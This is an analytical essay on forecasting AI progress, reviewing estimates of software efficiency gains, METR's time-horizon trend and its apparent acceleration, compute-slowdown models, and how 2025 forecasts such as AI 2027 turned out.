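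Developers publish little about the compute they use in post-training, so these studies mostly leave out its contribution. That contribution may be large, since one estimate of the gain from early reasoning models is roughly 10× on science and mathematics tests. The newsletter's best guess of 10× a year includes post-training, though Ho says the figure might change from one day to the next. A lower rate, between 2× and 5× a year, comes from a single comparison of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used about as much training compute but did much worse on MMLU.

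Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. This figure is not quite comparable with the others because Tadepalli's main source measures the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score, rather than the compute needed to train it.

### Developers with different software

Parker Whitfill objects to the assumption that software quality depends only on the date, because it would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than universities. These hidden differences cause the selection bias described at the start, because developers know how good their methods are when they choose how much data and compute to use.

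Controlled experiments, which vary scale while keeping the software fixed, offer a check. They give a data exponent, β, of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues divided a yearly improvement by this exponent to get the rate of progress, so an exponent nine times too small inflates the rate by the same factor.

The correction divides the logarithm of the annual growth factor by nine, so if it applied to the whole 3× a year, the true figure would be 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their dataset, but Ho has since described the objection as potentially devastating.

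Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much developers differ in compute efficiency. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and estimated separate effects for compute, release period and developer. They estimated that a typical small developer would have needed 60 times as much compute to match Microsoft's models and 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's.

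Progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first and last periods, or about 3.5× a year. Microsoft's lead over small developers was therefore equal to more than three years of average progress. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

Including developer effects answers only part of Whitfill's objection, because a company can still decide how much compute to give each model after seeing how well its latest methods work.

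### The search for the missing inventions

Ho and colleagues' rate implied that software became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large should be traceable to specific inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them by experiment. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older one, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

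Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that determines each unit's output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a change in how the network rescales its internal values reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Different learning rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

The savings also overlapped. Four changes since the original 2017 Transformer would have saved a factor of 3.43 if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they saved only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the old engine, so the swap would exaggerate how much the newer engine contributed.

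They found that the modern Transformer needed 6.28 times less compute than an LSTM (long short-term memory), the older design that processes text one token after another. (This figure is from the paper's first version, of November 2025, and differs from the 7.9× cited at the start for the combined improvements, which comes from the same kind of comparison.) Estimates from other studies added 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network on each token, 3× for better datasets and 1.6× for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to about 60×, leaving a factor of more than 350 unaccounted for.

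Gundlach and colleagues found most of it by varying the scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million on the same web text, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted a curve of loss against compute. The curves for the old and modern Transformers were almost parallel, so the improvements between them saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The LSTM's curve was flatter, so the Transformer's advantage grew from 6.28× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at about 3 × 10¹⁶.

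### From small runs to the frontier

If the advantage grows as a power of compute, two points are enough to find the exponent:

exponent = log(26 ÷ 6.28) ÷ log(3 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵) = log 4.14 ÷ log 30 ≈ 0.42

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. At 10²³ FLOP, eight orders of magnitude above the first point, the advantage is

6.28 × (10⁸)^0.42 ≈ 14,000×

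Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to many runs and estimated a total gain of 21,400× for a run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP, including the extra 2× for mixture-of-experts. On the same terms, the two-point calculation would give about 37,000×. They attribute 846× to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers that followed Kaplan's rule for model size, nearly 10× to the Chinchilla correction, and only about 2.6× to everything else. The first two changes make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the Transformer with about 20% of the gains in their data.

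For the largest budgets of 2023, the total is 6,930×, or 2.23× a year since 2012. The 22,000× that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is about 3.2 times that total.

This result changes what "3× a year" means. Suppose developers switched to Transformers in 2017, invented nothing afterwards, and increased training compute 4.2× a year. With an exponent of 0.42, their advantage over LSTMs would still grow 1.8× a year, and an analyst would record this as steady software progress. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves give 63% a year for modern Transformers measured against LSTMs, and zero for the same models measured against ordinary Transformers. The estimate depends on which older method is the baseline, and a rate measured against an abandoned method is weak evidence of how fast current methods are improving.

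The size of the effect at the frontier is much less certain than its direction. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates across about six orders of magnitude from data that span fewer than two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports a measured advantage of about 28× at roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. Using that as the second point lowers the exponent to 0.32 and the advantage at 10²³ FLOP to about 2,500×, less than a fifth of the earlier figure.

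The two-point formula gives the Transformer an advantage of nearly 300× for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but an earlier study put it at 20× to 50×. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. They have good evidence that the largest gains depended on scale but weak evidence for any particular number at 10²³ FLOP, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their case conclusive.

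Their total for improvements that do not depend on scale may even be too high. They counted mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOP, and the other found 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP. Without mixture-of-experts, the total falls from 2.6× to about 1.3×.

### Better data

At 10× a year, software would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024. Yet the two models have broadly similar designs. In *most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that it is misleading to call all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic". Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages, but now they use heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They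 also pay for training data. Surge AI, which supplies it, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2025.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an experiment published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, compared the gains from newer training data with those from newer model designs. The researchers took a publicly documented model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while moving from the 2019 design, GPT-2, to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two thirds of the combined gain.

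The experiment starts after the switch to Transformers, so it leaves out the largest invention in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Its small scale also favours improvements in data over improvements in design. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from carefully chosen text than a large model, which can learn from much more of what is available. Strict filtering would force a large model to repeat the same text many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering became less useful as compute grew, until with enough compute it was best not to filter at all. Some design improvements, such as those that keep long training runs stable, matter mainly because they make large runs possible, and a test at 10¹⁹ FLOP cannot measure that benefit.

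Supply can limit the gains from better data. Most of the newer datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve data by selecting from a fixed stock. The researchers did not test synthetic data or new text written by experts, which might prolong the gains.

### Learning from larger models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% of its training compute. This is an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold if one excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which the smaller one needed to learn as it did.

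Synthetic data creates the same problem when a larger model generates it. Microsoft's Phi models relied heavily on such data, which may explain much of the company's 60-fold advantage in Mertens and colleagues' estimates. Distillation reduces the compute needed to train the small model, but it doesn't help a developer whose model is already the most capable, because there is no better model to learn from.

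Neither data nor distillation fully explains the fast estimates. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress. But developers often do not disclose how they trained a model, so nobody can be sure the exclusions worked.

### Whether the gains compound

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling on LessWrong, has suggested that efficiency gains may not compound. Forecasts of effective compute multiply the yearly gains together, but two methods that each halve the compute required may remove the same waste, in which case using both saves little more than using one.

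Experiments give this some support. Gundlach and colleagues measured savings that overlap. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, multiplying the gains from data and design gives 44×, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year gives only 15× over six years. The researchers describe the two gains as mostly independent because adding a data effect to a design effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add up in test scores do not necessarily multiply in compute, which is the measure forecasters use.

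Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also doubts that software can have improved several-fold every year. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has no experience of training language models, divides the improvements into five groups:

| Kind of improvement | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|
| Core learning method | the Transformer, then probably less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year |
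| Methods that let models handle long texts | very important, but hard to quantify |
| Adjustments to particular hardware and training set-ups | perhaps 20× over a crude first version, with a ceiling |
| Better data and distillation | important; distillation explains most of the fall in the cost of running models |
| Changes that efficiency does not measure | reasoning, learning from human feedback, handling images, using tools |

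The hardware adjustments cannot sustain exponential growth forever, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and storing a number takes at least one bit. Forecasters can also count them twice. Suppose a developer runs its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed, then buys more chips, and coordinating them lowers this to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. A forecaster who counts the repair as a 1.5× gain in software and also counts the new chips at 60% has counted the same 1.5× twice.

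Byrnes suspects that this happened when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that such improvements amounted to about 4× a year, though Byrnes is unsure how Amodei arrived at that number. At that rate, the gain over seven years would be 16,000-fold, which Byrnes finds absurd. The seven-year figure may be unfair to Amodei, who said that progress had probably sped up since 2020, when his team estimated 1.68× a year.

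As a check, Byrnes looked at AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning methods, 2.5× from hardware adjustments and 8× from data. He chose the last three factors to fit the total, so his breakdown is only a possible explanation. The total is more useful. Dividing it by the 6× from cheaper hardware leaves a cost reduction from software of about 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9× a year.

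That figure and the 1.57× a year in Patel's experiment are both well below the estimates of 3× to 20×. Both come from small models. We would expect lower figures from small models if software gains grow with scale, but the tests, years and measurement methods also differ.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The high estimates mostly describe how fast others catch up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once a model has reached it. Scher's 16× a year measures this, as does any line through models with the same score. A developer at the frontier instead needs to know how much further a given amount of compute will go with next year's methods when nobody has yet reached the next level.

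Catching up is easier because followers can distil the leading model, know that the goal is achievable, and may have learned how the leader got there. If the first developer to reach a score used compute wastefully, the followers' progress looks faster still. Followers can also tune their models to established tests without improving them as much at real work. The catch-up rate is still the right one to use for predicting how soon a capability will spread to developers with small budgets.

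Mertens and colleagues measured both catching up and shared progress in the same data. For catching up, they tracked the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after adjusting for guessing, a level a model first passed in January 2023. By March 2025, when their data end, that compute had fallen 50-fold among major developers, or at least 6× a year. With small developers included, it had fallen 8,000-fold, or roughly 60× a year. Shared progress, estimated from all 809 models, was about 3.5× a year. The estimated rate therefore depends on whether the analyst follows the average or the most efficient models, and on whether small developers are included.

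They found that training compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They estimated that compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of their last, and concluded that scale alone could account for the whole improvement in scores.

The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which works out to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. A 5,000-fold increase would put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. The broad conclusion would hold even if compute rose only 500-fold, because compute would still account for about three quarters of the combined growth from compute and shared software progress, on a logarithmic scale. The study also ends in early 2025 and relies on pretraining compute, so it provides little evidence about the gains from reasoning models since then.

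### If training compute stops growing

Suppose software appears to improve 3× a year while training compute grows 5× a year, and compute then stops growing. How fast software improves after that depends on what produced the 3× gain.

| Main source of the 3× | After training compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| Many small inventions | 3× a year continues, provided that researchers can still run enough experiments |
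| An old invention that gains with scale | about 1.5× a year |
| Better data | 3× a year continues until developers run out of better data or money to buy it |
| Distillation from larger models | small models keep improving until they approach the largest; the frontier does not move |

The second row uses the exponent of 0.42 from the LSTM comparison. While compute grows 5× a year, the Transformer's advantage grows by 5^0.42, or nearly 2× a year. Dividing the total efficiency gain of 3× a year by that leaves about 1.5× from everything else. At 1.5× a year, a further 100-fold gain in efficiency would take about 11 years instead of four.

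Forethought makes a similar calculation for the past, holding compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This cuts Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 from 21,400-fold to 155-fold and lengthens the doubling time from about seven months to 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once. Elsewhere in their paper, Gundlach and colleagues give a lower figure for 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 20-fold, which is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would yield in ten years.

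An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how complete the stall could be. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms, *A*, by training compute, *T*. The appendix replaces it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

As long as *A* is smaller than *T*, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once *A* exceeds *T*, capability stays at *T*², and further algorithmic improvements have no effect until compute grows. A forecaster with data only from years when both *A* and *T* grew could not tell this model from the usual one.

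A halt in training compute might also make it harder to discover new methods. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by only a factor of six, and a future method might even do worse than existing ones until it was tried at a larger scale. Small trials can also overstate a method's benefit. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones.

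None of this proves that progress at a fixed scale must be slow. Forethought points out that if each scale has its own set of useful inventions, the number found at past scales is a poor guide to how many remain at the current one. The most direct evidence so far comes from 2025, when capabilities rose although training compute grew little, according to Epoch AI. Ho thinks better data explains the gains more easily than old inventions used at a larger scale, since the scale had hardly changed.

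## 2025 to 2026: projecting capability directly from the calendar

With estimates of software progress ranging from 3× to 20× a year, some forecasters have stopped multiplying inputs. Instead, they plot a measure of capability against model release dates and extend the line. Since 2025 the usual measure has been METR's time horizon, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

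### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and related work. The easiest, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script, take a professional a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the hardest tasks take eight hours or more. METR had skilled people attempt most of the tasks and used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. It then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

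probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and β describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon was typically about a fifth as long, which makes β about 0.86. With that β, a model would still complete about 12% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

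The horizon describes how difficult a task is, and when AI agents can complete a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

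GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had one of 110 minutes in April 2025. Over that period, the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that models take about 14 months, or two doublings, to go from completing a task half the time to completing it 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

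### A steeper line since 2024

Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 was above the long-run trend and that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR (2026) published new estimates in January from a larger set of 228 tasks, including 31 that take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the earlier set. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper. The last column of the table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 Anthropic model whose revised horizon is 320 minutes.

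| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, both sets | 196 days | 3.6× | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6× | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9× | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10× | May 2027 |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 17× | February 2027 |

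The choice of starting year and task set moves the projected date by almost a year and a half, although every row describes the same kind of progress and starts from the same model. The change in tasks explains part of the difference. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the trend since 2024 was also much faster on the original tasks, so the new set can't explain all of the acceleration.

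Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, relied mostly on the long-run trend for a forecast in mid-January 2026. The best measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) abandoned the forecast and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. Even the 109-day doubling time in METR's original data would have given about 65 hours.

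By then the tests could barely measure the best models. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, which left few tasks that could distinguish it from a better model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR had also timed humans on only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the times for the others.

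### What a straight line assumes

A forecaster who extrapolates a capability trend does not need to estimate hidden inputs, such as how fast software improved, how much compute went into post-training, or how much a tenfold increase in compute helps. The time horizon is measured on the finished model, so it reflects all of these in whatever proportions developers used them. This includes the effect of post-training, which studies of software progress mostly miss.

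Errors in the level of the trend also have a limited effect on forecasts. If every horizon were ten times too long, the true line would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, less than two years at the original rate. The slope seems fairly robust to errors in the human times, too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes. Individual horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, a bias the reanalysis did not test.

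None of this shows that the growth will last. The formula that Whitfill and colleagues used to infer software progress can be turned round, with all growth rates in logarithms:

growth of horizon = return to compute × (growth of training compute + software progress)

The horizon doubles at a constant rate only if the right-hand side of the equation stays constant. If budgets level off, faster software progress or a higher return has to make up the difference. Anyone who extends the line is therefore also implicitly forecasting budgets, chips and research.

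Suppose training compute grows 5× a year, software improves 3× and the horizon grows 3.6×. The return to compute is log 3.6 ÷ log 15, or about 0.47. If training compute stops growing but software keeps improving 3× a year, the horizon grows only 1.7× a year, and its doubling time lengthens from 6.5 to 16 months.

### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether the faster trend extends beyond METR's tasks. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score; the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon; an index of several mathematics tests; and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

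They fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, others bent upwards gradually, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The researchers compared the curves by fitting each to the early data, checking how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then adding another observation and repeating the test. This penalises flexible curves that follow past data closely but forecast badly.

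On the first three measures, the two separate lines performed best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. The same few years of data are compatible with both a steady new rate and one that keeps rising.

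A single straight line best fitted the WeirdML V2 results, which showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. That could explain the difference, but the data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

It was also unclear which part of the change to reasoning models produced the faster trend. Within a few months, developers increased the compute a model uses while answering (inference compute), did more reinforcement learning after pretraining, and released models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. These changes depend on each other. Reinforcement learning encourages long reasoning because models often solve more problems that way. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, and it helps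 much more if training has taught the model to use it. Because most models have either all three features or none, comparing models cannot separate their effects. Limiting a trained model to short reasoning would show how much longer reasoning helps after that training, but not how much the training or the longer reasoning would have helped alone.

The distinction matters because the three have different limits. Suppose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows 25× a year while the total grows 5×. Its share reaches 25% after two years and would reach 100% during the third, after which reinforcement learning compute could grow no faster than the total. Inference compute isn't capped in this way, but it adds to the cost of every task. If either caused most of the acceleration, the trend since 2024 may partly reflect a change that developers can make only once.

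The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests in November to work that matters for automating AI research. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

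Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, METR horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may depend on who is timed. In an earlier METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the software, so a task timed by a company's own staff will seem much shorter. A constant 33-fold gap would also amount to only five doublings, or between 1.2 and 2.7 years at the rates METR has measured. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October. This is potentially more serious because it would mean that the benchmark has the wrong slope for real work, though four months at one company is a short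 record.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues' claim that capability growth slows in proportion to compute growth rests on a model of software progress. Compute for experiments is the bottleneck in this model, and improvements become harder to find as software gets better. If *A* is software efficiency and *E* is the compute used for experiments,

software progress ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

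where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly ideas become harder to find (it is unrelated to the β in METR's curve). Progress settles at a constant rate only when the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. That requires λ times the growth of *E* to equal β times the growth of *A*, so

software progress = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experimental compute

With compute growing as fast as it has been, software reaches this rate within months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of all R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the formula for the horizon becomes

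growth of horizon = return to compute × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon and R&D compute each grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, the return to compute must therefore also have been constant. As long as it remains constant, a slowdown in compute growth will slow the horizon's growth proportionally.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the constant return with the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which they had also used to estimate software progress. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly, and a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Adjusting for each model's departure from the compute-optimal balance of parameters and data raised the share to 95%, but they did not consider evidence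 from two families decisive.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute, which grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delay is longer at 80% because models reach that milestone later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. For an abrupt slowdown,

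delay = (original date − start of slowdown) × (old growth ÷ new growth − 1)

If growth fell to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone projected for the start of 2029 would arrive two years late, and one projected for the start of 2031 would arrive six years late. A forecaster can therefore be nearly right about the next few doublings but very wrong about the distant milestone that motivated the forecast.

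The model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. It treats compute as the only limit on research, so millions of capable AI researchers would not speed it up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say their forecast holds only until such an explosion begins, if one is possible. Because the model assumes there is no explosion, their seven-year delay is not evidence against one.

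Since 2024, the horizon on METR's revised tasks has grown at more than twice its long-run rate, while estimates of training compute show no comparable increase. Unless compute for experiments grew much faster than compute for training, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has risen. If the higher ratio lasts, a compute slowdown would start from a faster trend, and the milestones would arrive earlier than in the 2025 forecast. If the rise came from a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, the old ratio would give the better forecast.

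### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thought there were good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would produce a jump in capability, perhaps to a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that the jump had not come, and GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Horizons had doubled every 135 days that year, faster than before, but he thought the data could also reflect a single bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by progress near the historical rate. *trust me bro just one more rl scale*, another Redwood Research post, also described the effect of reinforcement learning as somewhat above-trend progress rather than a massive break.

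Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years. He gave a 25% chance of an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028, which would require an average doubling time of 96 days.

He was right that the jump had not happened by August, but his revision now looks too large. METR's new tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon to 3 hours and 34 minutes, which removes about a third of the shortfall from eight hours, measured in doublings. Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours in February 2026, six months after the date he had considered. The revised trend since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, was faster than the pace he had thought unlikely, although it refers to the 50% horizon. He had first expected a large increase in one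 input to bring a large and immediate gain. When he corrected that view, he gave considerable weight to a few months of data from tests that METR was about to revise.

Epoch AI reviewed a larger set of forecasts, from 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

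| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 41% |
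| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, with Cybench the clearest miss. Some had expected developers to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because they would invite scrutiny. The forecasters did much worse on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but many forecasters also assumed that revenue would grow 2× to 3× a year, which would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting level of about $6.4 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8×.

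People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Accurate forecasts of next year's scores are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for transformative AI is right. People who agree about future scores can still disagree about how much useful work a given score represents.

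In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that contained predictions of both kinds. It described how AI might automate programming and then advance to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months.

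The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The average also depends on the method used to calculate it. Lifland and Kokotajlo got their headline figure by grouping predictions by category, whereas the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

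If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But this conversion is also a projection from the calendar. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, and including this in their model moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% in July 2026 and to 70–90% in August.

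### Adding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, its term for the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Until August 2026, it used time horizons to estimate the capability required. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR's revision and results from new models. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

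One forecaster cut the requirement by two thirds after seeing a single model, which shows how uncertain the target of the extrapolation is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave this uncertainty as a main reason for adding other measures. They were unsure what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less effective compute than the last, and their answers lead to very different dates.

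Cotra's account of long tasks suggests why the time horizon may lose its meaning. People can rarely split a one-hour debugging task, but a team can divide a month's work and nearly always divides a year's. AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks and coordinate well might therefore complete much longer projects without improving at the skill the horizon measures. Cotra doubted this would fully work, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

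Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, has a clearer endpoint. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the excess over 1:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂ ((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months and a final uplift of 20×. The excess over 1× has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Raising the final uplift to 32×, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months.

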